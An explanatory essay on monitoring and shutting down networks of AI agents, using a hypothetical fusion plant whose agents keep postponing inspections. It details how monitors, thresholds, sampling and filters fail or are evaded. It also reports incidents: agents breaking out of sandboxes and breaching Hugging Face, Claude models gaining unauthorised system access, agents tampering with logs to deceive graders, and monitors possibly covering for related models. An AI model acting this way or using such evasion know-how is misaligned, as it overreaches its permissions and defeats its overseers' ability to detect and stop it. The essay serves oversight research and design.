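Losing the shared memory is one case of what Tomašev and colleagues call the leakage problem. A network has economic value because it can affect the world, but every channel it uses to do so could also let dangerous capabilities out or help a failure spread.

In their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues sort containment measures by how much they burden the people using the AI. Light measures, such as firewalls, are about as burdensome as adopting a software library. Medium ones, such as constant outside supervision or special hardware, noticeably slow the work. Limiting the system to a few yes-or-no answers would be a heavy measure. They predict that developers in a race will avoid heavy containment because anyone who adopted it would fall behind. They also warn that researchers may break an awkward container themselves to get around its limits. Turchin thinks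 a very well isolated AI would be useful for little more than abstract mathematics.

The right amount of inspection differs from link to link in a network. Holding every message at a gateway for an hour would hardly affect repair planning, but it would make plasma control impossible. The link that can do damage fastest therefore allows the least time for inspection.

Competition also pressures suppliers to skip safety checks, because the checks make an agent slower and more expensive, and buyers may prefer a rival without them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest safety certificates that would let careful suppliers charge more, but they concede that it isn't always possible to estimate the risks of a complex task in advance.

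Human approval could make it safer to keep the channels open, but reviewers would find it hard to stay alert. Suppose each of the 1,000 agents produces ten outputs a day that affect the outside world. If a person needs two minutes to check one, the day's 10,000 outputs take 333 hours, a full working day for about 42 people. If one output in 10,000 is dangerous, each reviewer will see one roughly every 42 working days, after approving about 10,000 harmless ones. A manager who saw how rarely the reviewers objected would also be tempted to cut the time for each check from two minutes to ten seconds.

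Tomašev and colleagues think human approval is probably necessary for consequential decisions but warn that it may not be enough. A highly capable system might manipulate the reviewers or produce more requests than they could handle. Requests from ordinary business could also overwhelm them as the network grew, without any attempt to do so.

Hiring more reviewers would not help if the harm does not show in any single output. Each postponement at the plant has a reasonable justification, so a reviewer who saw the requests one at a time could approve them all. Requiring approval works well for a few large, slow decisions, such as whether to restart the reactor after a fault, but it is a poor way to notice a pattern spread over hundreds of small ones.

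### Could a perfect gatekeeper exist?

A computer program would not get tired as a reviewer does, and an ideal one would block every harmful action and allow every harmless one. In *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; journal version 2021), Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues argue that no program could do this for a superintelligence, a hypothetical agent far more intelligent than the most gifted people. Tomašev and colleagues cite this paper when they say that strict containment may not be fully achievable even for an individual agent.

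The proof relies on the halting problem, the task of telling whether a program will stop or run forever. In 1936, Alan Turing and Alonzo Church independently showed that no procedure can do this correctly for every program and input.

Suppose a procedure, Harm(R, D), always reported correctly whether running program R on input D would harm people. A second procedure, Control, could then block harmful runs and allow the rest. For any program T and input I, we could also build a program called HaltHarm that first runs T on I, sealed off from the world, and then harms people if that run ever finishes. HaltHarm therefore causes harm exactly when T stops on I.

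Applying Harm to HaltHarm would reveal whether T stops on I. Since this would work for any T and I, it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Harm therefore cannot exist, and neither can Control, which needs a correct answer from Harm in every case.

The result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The paper defines containment as blocking a program when there is reason to predict harm and allowing it otherwise, so a box that blocks everything does not count as containment, even if it is safe. The result also concerns a procedure that has to be right about every possible program, so people may still be able to judge a particular program or a restricted class of programs. Yampolskiy, who doubts that anyone could fully control advanced AI, accepts that people can verify a simple program that plays noughts and crosses from its source code.

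Alfonseca and colleagues also concede that engineers have applied formal verification, which uses mathematics to check that a program behaves correctly, to tasks such as train scheduling. But they argue that a superintelligence would not fit the necessary restrictions, because it could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input. They also observe that people run billions of programs without proof of safety and are confident in practice that nothing terrible will happen. They think it is not obvious whether that confidence would be justified for a superintelligence.

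Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, builds on the proof to work out what remains possible. In his setting, an AI assistant writes programs and a gatekeeper decides which ones may run. If the rule forbids some action, the gatekeeper can confirm any violation by running the program until the violation happens. It cannot confirm the safety of every safe program, because a program that has not yet performed the forbidden action might do so at the next step.

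One of his example programs searches the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes, and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved or disproved.

Rules about secrets are even harder to check. Pérez-Acle counts a program as confidential if it publishes the same report whichever of two secrets it receives. Two reports that agree so far may differ later. If one report is shorter so far, the program may be leaking the secret, or it may just be slower in that run. No procedure can confirm every confidential program as confidential or every leaky program as leaky.

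A gatekeeper that does not need to judge every program correctly has more options. It can admit only the kinds of program it is able to check and refuse all others, even harmless ones. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to the core of an operating system, works this way. The gatekeeper can also set a time limit. A checker can then answer any question about what a program does within that limit, but for some programs, a checker that is always correct needs about as long as running the program would take. The gatekeeper can also run the program in a sandbox and intercept the forbidden action when the program attempts it.

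The hard cases also seem to be rare unless someone creates them on purpose. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million short programs at random and found that 1.6 per cent were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30 per cent of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe programs of any length. He cautions that these figures do not estimate how deployed agents behave. But they suggest that the impossibility proof matters most when an adversary shapes its behaviour to fool the checker, and much less for an accident like the inspection loop.

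A network of narrow AI systems does not necessarily escape the proof, because restricting each system does not automatically restrict the network. Turing's theoretical machine is a simple device that follows fixed rules to read and write an unlimited tape, and with the right rules it can carry out any computation. Simple systems that share a large writable database could in principle come close to this ability. A real database is finite, so a checker could in theory examine every state of the network, but the number of states doubles with each added bit of memory.

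The restrictions that make checking possible must also cover the connections between agents. If a gateway accepts only a date, a power level or a yes-or-no answer, it has to handle only a small, known set of messages. This makes the gateway less flexible, because an agent with an unforeseen problem has no way to describe it.

The plant's staff cannot learn from any of these results which actions to forbid. Pérez-Acle's forbidden action is a single event specified in advance, whereas the plant's safety margin shrinks through many permitted postponements. He advises people who write rules to require something that a program visibly does, because a finite record can confirm it. A rule that the maintenance agent must record a completed inspection before each restart meets that standard, unlike a rule that the safety margin must never fall too low. A gateway could enforce the inspection rule without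 access to the inner workings of the agents on either side. But someone at the plant would have to suspect that inspections were at risk before writing the rule.

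## What would continuous monitoring require?

To notice slipping inspections early enough to write a rule about them, the staff at the fusion plant would have to watch the whole network while it ran. They would need signals of group behaviour, and monitors that cover the places where problems start and do not all miss the same things. They would also need enough people to check alarms quickly, and someone with authority to stop an agent before anyone had proved it was doing harm.

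OpenAI and Anthropic have published how they monitor agents inside their own companies. Each can read most of what its agents write. The plant's staff could not do that with products from five suppliers, so they would probably get worse results.

### Signals of a group acting as one

Tomašev and colleagues would monitor a network for signs of a patchwork AGI, namely tasks that only the group can solve and the busy, stable clusters they call intelligence cores. They would also look for sudden jumps in ability, especially in a group that is gathering resources and coordinating more closely.

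Clusters are the easiest of these to compute. In an interaction graph, each agent is a point, and a line joins any two agents that exchange messages. In this hypothetical example, the graph covers the plant's five agents, the pump manufacturer's diagnostic agent and an agent at the bearing supplier.

| Pair of agents | Messages in week 1 | Messages in week 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasting and trading | 200 | 220 |
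| Trading and plasma control | 40 | 50 |
| Maintenance and plasma control | 30 | 40 |
| Maintenance and security | 15 | 20 |
| Trading and maintenance | 10 | 180 |
| Maintenance and diagnostic | 5 | 160 |
| Trading and diagnostic | 0 | 90 |
| Diagnostic and bearing supplier | 0 | 40 |
| Total | 300 | 800 |

Among the seven agents, the number of pairs in contact rose only from six to eight, out of a possible 21, so counting connections would reveal little. But messages among the trading, maintenance and diagnostic agents rose from 5 per cent of the traffic (15 of 300) in the first week to 54 per cent (430 of 800) half a year later. The new contact between the trading and diagnostic agents deserves the closest look, because a trading agent has little reason to consult a pump manufacturer except to find out how long a worn pump can keep running.

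The same cluster could also be a well-run repair service, so the staff would want to test what the group can do. Suppose they set 100 planning tasks. The best of the three agents solves 35 alone, and 50 can be solved by at least one agent working alone. Together, the three solve 62. That is 27 more than the best agent, but 13 of those came from passing each task to an agent that could already do it. The other 14, which no agent solved alone, are the sign of a collective ability. Nobody could run this test on every possible group, since 1,000 agents can form about 166 million groups of three, so the staff would use the graph to pick out the few worth testing.

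Information theory offers a more general measure. Mutual information, written I, is the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. If X and Y are signals from two agents and Z is an outcome, a simple measure of synergy is what the signals reveal together minus what each reveals alone:

Synergy = I(X, Y; Z) − I(X; Z) − I(Y; Z)

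Suppose two agents each send one of two signals every day, apparently at random, and the plant postpones an inspection exactly when the signals match. Each signal alone provides 0 bits of information about whether the inspection will be postponed, but the two together provide 1 bit because they determine the outcome. The synergy is therefore 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 bit, and someone who studied the agents one at a time would never find the connection.

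A more realistic plant might postpone an inspection only when prices are high and the diagnostic agent reports that the pump can wait. If each condition holds half the time, independently of the other, knowing either one gives about 0.31 bits of information about the decision and knowing both gives 0.81, which leaves a synergy of 0.19. The measure can be negative when two agents repeat the same information, because the formula subtracts it twice. In 2010, Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed a way to separate repeated information from true synergy, but researchers still disagree about how to define the parts.

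The measure also requires a lot of data. Twenty agents with two possible signals each can produce more than a million combinations, and an observer would have to see many of them repeatedly. A high value does not indicate danger, since any good team would also have one. Synergy is therefore more useful for examining a few suspicious agents than for scanning a whole network.

AI systems can influence each other without exchanging messages. Tomašev and colleagues point to economic research in which pricing algorithms learned to keep prices high merely by observing the market. The graph would not show this kind of influence, but staff can measure its results directly. For example, they can count overdue inspections each week without a theory of emergence. If they kept that count, it would probably reveal the inspection loop before any of the other signals discussed here.

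### Thresholds and trends

The simplest way to turn a signal into an alarm is to set a limit, such as 20 requests a week to postpone an inspection. Tomašev and colleagues expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed limit. They cite Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. If a gateway blocks the trading agent's 21st request each week, and the agent learns from its results, it may drift towards 20 requests for longer postponements without intending to evade the limit.

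Tomašev and colleagues recommend limits that change over time and that agents cannot see, much as a company does not know which invoices its auditor will check. But suppliers need to know the rules to build agents that follow them. Hidden rules can also lead agents to guess, as in the Hugging Face incident, where agents put much of their effort into working out how an unseen scorer would judge them. Anthropic acknowledged in an April 2026 risk update that its own safeguards rely significantly on obscurity and would work less well against an adversary who knew the details.

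A gradual change may never cross a limit. Suppose an alarm sounds when postponed inspections rise by 50 per cent from one month to the next. If they rise by 10 per cent a month, the number triples in a year without setting off the alarm. Tomašev and colleagues think a patchwork AGI might also emerge gradually, with no clear moment of arrival, so they would track both the level of a group's abilities and how fast they grow.

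A trend is only visible against a fixed baseline, and the security agent's baseline for normal traffic keeps shifting. The staff would do better to compare each month with the same month in the plant's first year, which would also account for high winter prices. They would still get false alarms whenever the business changed for good reasons.

The cooperation among OpenAI's agents also grew over weeks. According to the timeline in OpenAI's technical report, an agent first wrote a file to the shared software service on 20 April, and another posted a request for a missing file on 12 May. On 26 May agents used the service to reach outside computers. The first confirmed two-way coordination on a second copy of the service came on 17 June, more than three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A chart of these events would have shown cooperation increasing before the more striking surge in July.

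### Coverage inside one company

A signal is useful only if someone collects it where the trouble occurs. In its February 2026 report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic described an AI supervisor that checked the coding agents of more than 90 per cent of employees. It ran on at least 10 per cent of the agents' code edits and commands, but covered a larger share because each check included everything the agent had done earlier in the task. A small minority of employees had opted out, for example because they worked with customer data that needed stronger privacy protection than the monitor could provide.

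By April, Anthropic had a monitor for the more capable Claude Mythos Preview. For most employees, it read all output containing written reasoning from the most common agent tools. But it covered only a minority of the agents running in sandboxes and left out most evaluations. On 30 July, the company disclosed that during evaluations, Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems from a misconfigured test environment run by another organisation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that earlier safety work had overlooked evaluations, especially those run by third parties.

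OpenAI had a similar gap. Before the Hugging Face incident, it had focused on monitoring agents' written reasoning during internal coding, but the attack came from an evaluation. Both companies had put their strongest monitoring on everyday work and had incidents in tests where they had deliberately relaxed the usual safeguards.

Both have since widened their coverage. OpenAI aims to monitor every workload in which a model has access to tools, and Anthropic now monitors most other internal use of its frontier agents. Coverage can still have gaps. Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 lists a case of unmonitored, unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources, according to a commentary by thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*.

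Checking only a sample of messages saves money, but it weakens the monitoring of a network more than the monitoring of one agent. A random 10 per cent sample would catch about 43 of the 430 messages inside the plant's cluster, enough to show that the cluster is busy. But if each postponement depends on a chain of three messages, from trading to maintenance, from maintenance to the diagnostic agent, and back, the chance that the sample includes all three is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in 1,000. After 200 postponements, the staff would probably not have a single complete chain. Anthropic's supervisor avoids this problem by reading back through one agent's history, but no such history exists for a chain that runs through several companies.

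### What no single company can see

The plant's own logs would contain the first seven rows of the table. The last row, the traffic between the pump manufacturer and the bearing supplier, appears only in those companies' records. If each company has other customers, the cluster around the plant may be part of a much larger one, and none of the participants could find this out from its own logs.

AI developers face the same limit. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic said it could monitor its models far less well at other organisations than inside the company. It counted monitoring as only a weak safeguard against a model distorting decisions in a government that used it.

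Combining logs requires a common format. Tomašev and colleagues want standard logs that record each agent's instructions, tool use, environment state and output. They would store transactions and decisions in a ledger that allows new entries but no changes to old ones. Each entry would include a short code computed from the entry before it, so if someone altered an entry, the code in the next one would no longer match. The companies would also need to keep the same reference number on a request as it passed between their systems. Otherwise, the plant's log would show a question going out and the bearing supplier's log would show one coming in, with nothing to connect them.

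Agents can also be hard to count. Tomašev and colleagues note that an agent may disappear and restart, copy itself, or work through subordinate agents. If a supplier replaces an agent every day with a fresh copy under a new name, a month's graph shows 30 agents with little traffic each, but if 30 copies share one name, it shows one very busy agent. The persistent identifiers proposed for containment would also make these measurements more reliable.

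Companies have reasons to keep their logs private. A rival could learn from the maintenance agent's messages which parts of the plant are wearing out, and from the trading agent's messages how it trades. As a compromise, companies could share only which agents communicated, when and how much. Monitors could then draw the graph but could not judge what a cluster was doing, and a rival who saw a sudden run of messages to a bearing supplier might still guess that a pump was failing.

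An independent body could hold the full records and show companies only the warnings that concern them. Tomašev and colleagues propose shared databases of incidents and vulnerabilities, open only to approved overseers and monitoring systems. They also warn that people or AI systems could take over such central infrastructure and disable it or use it for their own purposes. A store of every supplier's logs would also attract thieves.

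### A thousand false alarms a day

Better coverage produces more alarms, and most of them will be false if harmful events are rare. As an illustration, suppose a network has 10 million interactions a day and the monitor wrongly flags 0.01 per cent of the harmless ones:

10,000,000 × 0.0001 = 1,000 false alarms a day

1,000 × 30 minutes = 500 hours of review

500 hours ÷ 8 hours = 62.5, or about 63 people

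If ten interactions a day are harmful and the monitor catches nine of them, the reviewers receive 1,009 alarms, of which fewer than one in 100 is genuine. The 63 reviewers would also have no spare capacity. With three shifts covering the day, 21 would be on duty at a time and could clear 42 alarms an hour, about as many as would arrive. An extra burst of 300 alarms would take a full shift of reviewers more than seven hours to clear, even if they handled nothing else.

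Anthropic's real figures are similar. In February, its supervisor for Opus 4.6 raised around 10,000 flags a week. Reviewing them at half an hour each would have occupied 125 people full time. Instead, a second AI model removed common kinds of false alarm and another summarised the rest. A researcher read the summaries and about 20 full transcripts a week.

By April the filtering stage for one of the main monitors was discarding 95 per cent of flags, and researchers were reviewing about 50 cases a week. The same filtering rate would cut the 1,000 alarms in the illustration to 50, which three or four people could handle. But filters also discard real problems. When Anthropic inserted five transcripts of staged attacks into a day's traffic, the filtering stage let only four through.

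The monitoring failed in a more telling way when Mythos Preview twice deleted large numbers of computing jobs by accident. The first monitor flagged both events, but neither flag reached the researchers, probably because the filter emphasised signs of sabotage and other high-risk behaviour. A filter with the same priorities would probably discard a flag about a postponed inspection too.

People who see an alarm can wrongly dismiss it. In 2026, Anthropic was creating training environments faster than it could vet them, and human reviewers judged the ones its automated monitors flagged. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use longer. Its report on Opus 4.6 also supports the worry that routine approval dulls attention. Coding agents usually had to ask before running unfamiliar commands, but the requests were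 so rarely malicious that users approved them with little caution. Most users had set their agents to make code changes and run simple commands without asking.

### The time budget

A correct alarm can still come too late. Monitoring prevents harm only if:

detection + triage + decision + action < time to harm

Triage means checking whether an alarm is genuine and how serious it is. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If staff cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Notification and triage could therefore take an hour, plus the time needed to stop the agents. Any delay before the monitors flag the activity would add to that total.

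OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have caught the early activity and paged its security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face. If so, a one-hour response would easily have been fast enough. But OpenAI built the monitor, and it reconstructed this outcome after learning what the agents had done.

The fusion plant would need very different budgets for different processes. The times here are rough illustrations:

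| Process | Time to harm | Monitoring that could fit |
|---|---|---|
| Postponed inspections | Months | Weekly review by people |
| Power sales | Minutes | Automatic limits, with review afterwards |
| Plasma control | Milliseconds | Automatic protection configured in advance |

If the plasma became dangerous within 10 milliseconds, a 30-minute review would take 180,000 times as long as the time available. Hiring more reviewers or giving them better screens would not make the review fast enough. People can still choose the limits beforehand and study the records later, but a machine has to act in between. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues accept that automated overseers may need permission to stop agents. OpenAI is aiming for fully autonomous shutdown in severe cases, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

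Anthropic has introduced a real-time check in its internal evaluations. When a classifier detects an agent trying to break out of a test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The block doesn't have to wait for that person, but every false alarm now stops a harmless interaction. In the illustration, that would happen 1,000 times a day. This matters little in a test, which can be repeated, but much more if one of the blocked interactions was a command to a magnet.

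Monitoring after the fact is cheaper and still useful for slow or reversible harm. Anthropic presents its offline monitoring as a defence against threats it can recover from. A company can also start checking before a new agent is in wide use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights a 24-hour review that Anthropic introduced before deploying agents more broadly inside the company. A review like this would not catch the inspection loop, which took months to form.

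### Monitors that share a blind spot

In pilot tests described in the February report, Anthropic's supervisor detected 91 per cent of 187 simulated subtle attacks, all 37 in a set from the UK's AI Security Institute, and 98 per cent of 46 others. These figures do not include the effect of the filter that came after it.

Axios reports a much harder test, which it attributes to Anthropic's work on Opus 4.6. Anthropic put 40 specially designed attacks through its monitoring in ten trials. The monitoring missed 20 of them in every trial and caught eight in every trial, which leaves 12 that it caught in some trials but not others. Axios does not explain how Anthropic designed the attacks, so the result is hard to compare with the pilot tests.

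The monitor caught eight of the 40 attacks in all ten trials, 12 in only some trials, and 20 in none. An average trial therefore detected at least 23 per cent of the attacks. If every attack had faced that same chance of detection each time, only about three would have escaped all ten trials, so bad luck does not explain the 20 that did. Running the same monitor again would help with the 12 attacks it sometimes caught, but would probably do nothing for the 20 it never caught.

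Results from the later tests on Mythos Preview varied just as widely. The newer version of one monitor caught all of a set of synthetic transcripts of dangerous behaviour. But when a METR staff member spent three weeks probing the system, it caught almost none of the attacks that used the tester's best strategy. Anthropic has fixed some of the weaknesses the tester found, and thinks the model is unlikely to exploit the rest competently without being told about them.

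Anthropic's monitors also come from the same family of models as the agents they watch. Claude Opus 4.5 supervised Opus 4.6, and Opus 4.6 then supervised Mythos Preview. Anthropic considered whether one Claude model might cover for another and judged this unlikely, partly because researchers had spent tens of hours reading transcripts and seen no sign of it. It also staged scenarios in which a monitor might have reason to overlook another model's bad behaviour, and found nothing concerning. Anthropic concedes that these scenarios were few and probably not very realistic. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) objects that models can probably recognise such scenarios as artificial, which would weaken the evidence.

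Related models can also share a blind spot without colluding. Using different kinds of evidence protects against this better than adding a second, similar model. The plant could combine an AI monitor from another developer with a simple rule that flags overdue inspections and a vibration sensor on the pump whose readings no agent's reasoning can influence.

The records that monitors read must also be independent of the agents. OpenAI found that some of its agents had tried to erase or tamper with their message logs to deceive automated graders. None of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors used.

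The people in charge of monitoring also need to be independent. METR received an unredacted version of Anthropic's report and answers to more than two dozen questions, and it judged the public version's five redactions reasonable. It agreed that the overall risk was very low but not negligible, though it found parts of the reasoning weak. Reviews like this depend on the company's cooperation, and METR could only recommend changes. Tomašev and colleagues want several independent bodies with the power to investigate and intervene in networks of agents.

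### Who may act on a warning

OpenAI had warnings before the Hugging Face breach. In late May an internal team saw models reaching the open internet from their sandbox, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised another alert, which responders traced to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. The breach came two weeks later. Earlier detection alone would not necessarily have prevented it, because people had already detected the behaviour and let it continue.

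Under OpenAI's new rule, staff can continue after a severe alert only if they show that the alarm is false. In June, the evaluation continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI is also specifying who may pause activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. It is working on a way to end evaluations automatically if the people paged do not respond.

The rule is practical for evaluations because pausing one disrupts little. If the plant adopted it and received ten severe alerts a day, and staff could dismiss nine of them within half an hour, the tenth would still stop part of the plant every day. During a burst of alarms, the backlog alone would cause shutdowns.

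A shared scale of seriousness could help people agree in advance on when to act. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* borrows a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of threats. The institute, a policy think tank, proposes five warning levels above normal operation:

| Level | What observers have seen |
|---|---|
| 0 | Normal operation, with no indicators of loss of control |
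| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Multiple incidents in real use, with consistent patterns across different deployments |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in a single case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Fundamental failure of control, ineffective corrections, harm on a large scale |

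The seven indicators are scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in an unfamiliar situation, and gradual drift in behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) explains that the step from Level 3 to Level 4 depends on whether people can still reverse the situation.

The scale can be hard to apply. The Hugging Face incident began in a test, which suggests Level 1, but it reached another company's production systems. It also involved unauthorised access and attempts at deception, which fit parts of Level 4. The inspection loop raises a more basic problem, because it can run without any agent scheming, deceiving anyone or taking resources it should not have. A watch officer using these indicators would probably leave the plant at Level 0 while its safety margin shrank. A scale for networks of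 narrow AI would need indicators of how the agents behave as a group and of the plant's physical condition.

Authority at the plant is also divided. Each supplier can withdraw its own agent, and the operator can cut the links inside the plant, but neither controls the agents at the pump manufacturer or the bearing supplier. The operator would have to specify in its contracts who must respond to a warning, how quickly, and which links the night-shift engineer may cut without approval.

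## How do you stop a system that has no single off switch?

Suppose the night-shift engineer at the fusion plant stops the maintenance agent, as the contract allows. The program ends within a second, but the group of agents that has been postponing inspections may carry on, because much of what it depends on is running elsewhere.

### What keeps running

Earlier that evening, the maintenance agent asked the pump manufacturer's diagnostic agent how long a worn pump could last, and that agent passed part of the question to the bearing supplier. Both are still working on an answer that no one will read. In a larger network, these leftover tasks add up quickly. If an agent splits a job among three others, and each of them splits its share the same way, for four rounds in total, there are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 121 tasks. Stopping the first agent leaves 120 running.

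The engineer could send a cancellation down the same chain. If each handover works 95 per cent of the time, about 20 of the 121 tasks would survive, 15 of them in the last round. Sending the cancellation directly to every agent would leave only about six. Tomašev and colleagues point out that a coordinating agent can in principle deal with every member of a group without layers of hierarchy, and a stop signal could be sent the same way. But the sender would need a complete list of the agents.

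Other programs may also bring the agent back. Operators commonly set servers to restart any program that stops, since most stops are crashes. The trading agent, getting no reply, might look in a directory for another agent that can reschedule inspections. Stopping then becomes a race. Suppose that in each round the operator stops a share p of the N running agents, and each survivor starts b new ones:

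N in the next round = N × (1 − p) × (1 + b)

If the operator stops a share p of the agents each round and each survivor starts b new ones, the number of agents falls only if p is greater than b / (1 + b). When each survivor starts one new agent, the operator has to stop more than half of them per round. Stopping 90 per cent would shrink 1,000 agents to 200, then 40, then 8, while stopping 40 per cent would let them grow to 1,200 and then 1,440. If each survivor starts four, the operator has to stop more than 80 per cent. This calculation assumes that all agents are equally easy to find. That is optimistic, because the agents that survive the first round are probably the ones nobody knew about.

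Even without a restart, an agent's notes can outlast it. In the Hugging Face incident, the coordinator worked from notes left by the agent that founded the message board, so ending the founder's run would not have ended the project.

Stopping an agent can also leave its actions half done. The maintenance agent may have switched off a cooling pump for repair and stored the plan for switching it back on only in its own memory. If the engineer stops the trading agent too, the plant is still bound by the agent's contracts, which can't be undone the way a database undoes an incomplete change. Suppose the agent has sold 500 megawatt-hours for the next day at $60 each, and the plant can no longer deliver them. Buying the same amount elsewhere at $90 each would lose the plant $15,000.

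### Six ways to be hard to unplug

Six properties can make any system hard to unplug. It may gain power faster than people can react, or its growth and harmful effects may be hard to perceive. It may be redundant, so that no single failure stops it. Other valuable things may depend on it, it may have defences, and it may replicate. Each property comes in degrees, and a high degree of one can be enough to make a system hard to unplug.

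An emergent network is hard to stop for three reasons that largely follow from how it forms. It is hard to detect because nobody planned it or keeps a list of its members. It tends to be redundant because agents that can find partners can also find substitutes, although the plant has only one plasma-control agent. Other things also depend on it from the start because it forms from products already in use.

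The other three vary. Rapid gains might come with a better orchestrator, but a network can also improve slowly for years. The plant's network acquired a defence by accident when the security agent began restoring links that engineers cut. Agents can replicate only if somebody lets them create other agents, but a supplier also spreads copies when it sells the same product to ten more plants.

A network also has a weakness that a single system lacks, because it acts as one only while its parts coordinate. In 2000 the physicists Réka Albert, Hawoong Jeong and Albert-László Barabási showed that networks with a few highly connected hubs survive random failures well but break up quickly if someone removes the hubs. The engineer may therefore be able to end the emergent system by removing its hubs, while most of its agents keep doing their jobs.

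By week 26, the engineer would have to remove both the maintenance and trading agents to break up the plant's network. The maintenance agent took part in 400 of that week's 800 messages, but if the engineer removed only that agent, five of the remaining six could still reach one another, because the trading agent now contacts the diagnostic agent directly. In week 1, removing the maintenance agent would have cut off the pump manufacturer entirely. Only someone with an up-to-date graph would know that both agents now have to be removed.

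### From one process to the whole network

Broader measures require less knowledge about individual agents, but they interrupt more of everything else.

| Means of stopping | What the operator needs to know | What else it can interrupt |
|---|---|---|
| End a process | Where the agent runs and what would restart it | The agent's useful work |
| Cancel delegated work | Which tasks came from the agent, including those at other companies | Jobs for others that use the same results |
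| Revoke credentials | Which accounts and keys the agents use | Ordinary programs that share those accounts |
| Trip a circuit breaker | What to measure and where to set the threshold | Legitimate activity during a false alarm |
| Shut down computing | Which chips run the agents | Other customers in the same data centre |
| Cut networks | Which routes connect the parts | Payments, communications and the monitoring itself |

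Operators can end a process in an orderly way or immediately. An orderly stop lets the agent finish its current step and record what remains, which helps with the cooling pump but gives a misbehaving agent more time to act. In either case, the engineer has to disable the restart rule first.

Leases can cancel delegated work without anyone having to trace it. Each task has permission to run for, say, ten minutes, and the agent that ordered it has to keep renewing that permission. If the agent stops, its tasks lapse, and then so do any tasks ordered under them. A chain of four handovers would end within 40 minutes. However, a broken connection also prevents renewal, so a network fault lasting more than ten minutes would end healthy work too.

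Credentials are the passwords, keys and certificates that let an agent use other systems. Revoking them works even if nobody can find the agent, because the services it depends on will reject its requests. The effect may be delayed because many services accept a temporary pass without checking with the issuer each time. A pass valid for an hour may keep working for up to an hour after the operator revokes it. Revocation may also prevent the agent from switching a cooling pump back on.

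Shutting down computing requires knowing where the chips are. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) surveyed the measures governments could use and graded how ready the technology is. All three work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risk from AI. They found no technological obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or imposing restrictions there. But they gave their lowest grade, which means no working prototype exists, to chips that verify their own location and to controls on consumer computers.

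Barnett and colleagues consider it fairly straightforward to shut down AI systems that run only in data centres. If a system has spread to personal computers, they think finding it could be effectively impossible, and they are unsure whether shutting it down is technically feasible. Many policy proposals limit the computing power available for training new models, but such limits would not stop agents already running, which need far less computing power than their training took. A small plasma-control model, for example, might run on a cabinet of hardware inside the plant, where no data-centre operator could switch it off.

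Cutting a network can lock out the people trying to fix it. In October 2021 a faulty maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another and from the internet. The failure also took down internal tools that engineers would have used to repair it, so the company had to send staff to the data centres. An engineer who isolates the plant from outside agents needs a separate route for the people doing the work.

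### Breakers for accidents, escalation for adversaries

A circuit breaker can act before anyone understands the problem. American stock exchanges halt trading for 15 minutes when the S&P 500 share index falls 7 per cent in a day, do so again at 13 per cent, and close for the day at 20 per cent. The plant's breaker could also work in stages. If it detected a burst of postponement requests, it could first slow the link between trading and maintenance, then cut it, and finally restrict both agents to recommending actions.

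Gruetzemacher recommends such breakers for accidents and escalation against adversaries. People install breakers in advance and can reset them quickly, whereas officials authorise each step of an escalation deliberately and keep it in force until they have verified that the threat is gone. Three classes set how drastic either response should be:

| Class | Effect on infrastructure | Accidental cases | Adversarial cases |
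|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little restriction, at most one facility | Automatic kill switches, sandboxes, human checkpoints | Closer monitoring, isolation of particular systems, AI countermeasures |
| 1 | Substantial restrictions | Emergency shutdown orders, national network segmentation, emergency control of computing | Network shutdowns, denial of computing power, international response |
| 2 | Widespread emergency shutdown | Simultaneous shutdowns in several countries, links cut across borders | Shutdown of power and production, despite catastrophic side effects |

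As a rule of thumb, a class of measures makes sense when the incident is doing about as much damage as the measures would. Officials would also have to allow for the chance that the alarm is false or the shutdown fails. Suppose a shutdown costs $1 billion and would prevent $20 billion of harm if the alarm is real. It is worth ordering when the chance of a real alarm exceeds 5 per cent. If the shutdown has only an even chance of working, that threshold doubles to 10 per cent.

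Gruetzemacher lists automatic measures for Class 2 but concedes that breakers are generally unsuitable there, because a false alarm could do so much damage. He reserves them for extreme cases, such as when people have already lost the ability to respond. He also wants breakers to fail safe, so that a broken or compromised breaker disconnects the system. This is a sensible default for a trading link but may be a bad one for an agent steering a machine.

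Circuit breakers work best against fast events such as a market crash. The inspection loop is closer to what Gruetzemacher calls "slow capture", a gradual loss of control through dependence. Its breaker would therefore have to trip based on the number of overdue inspections rather than on sudden bursts.

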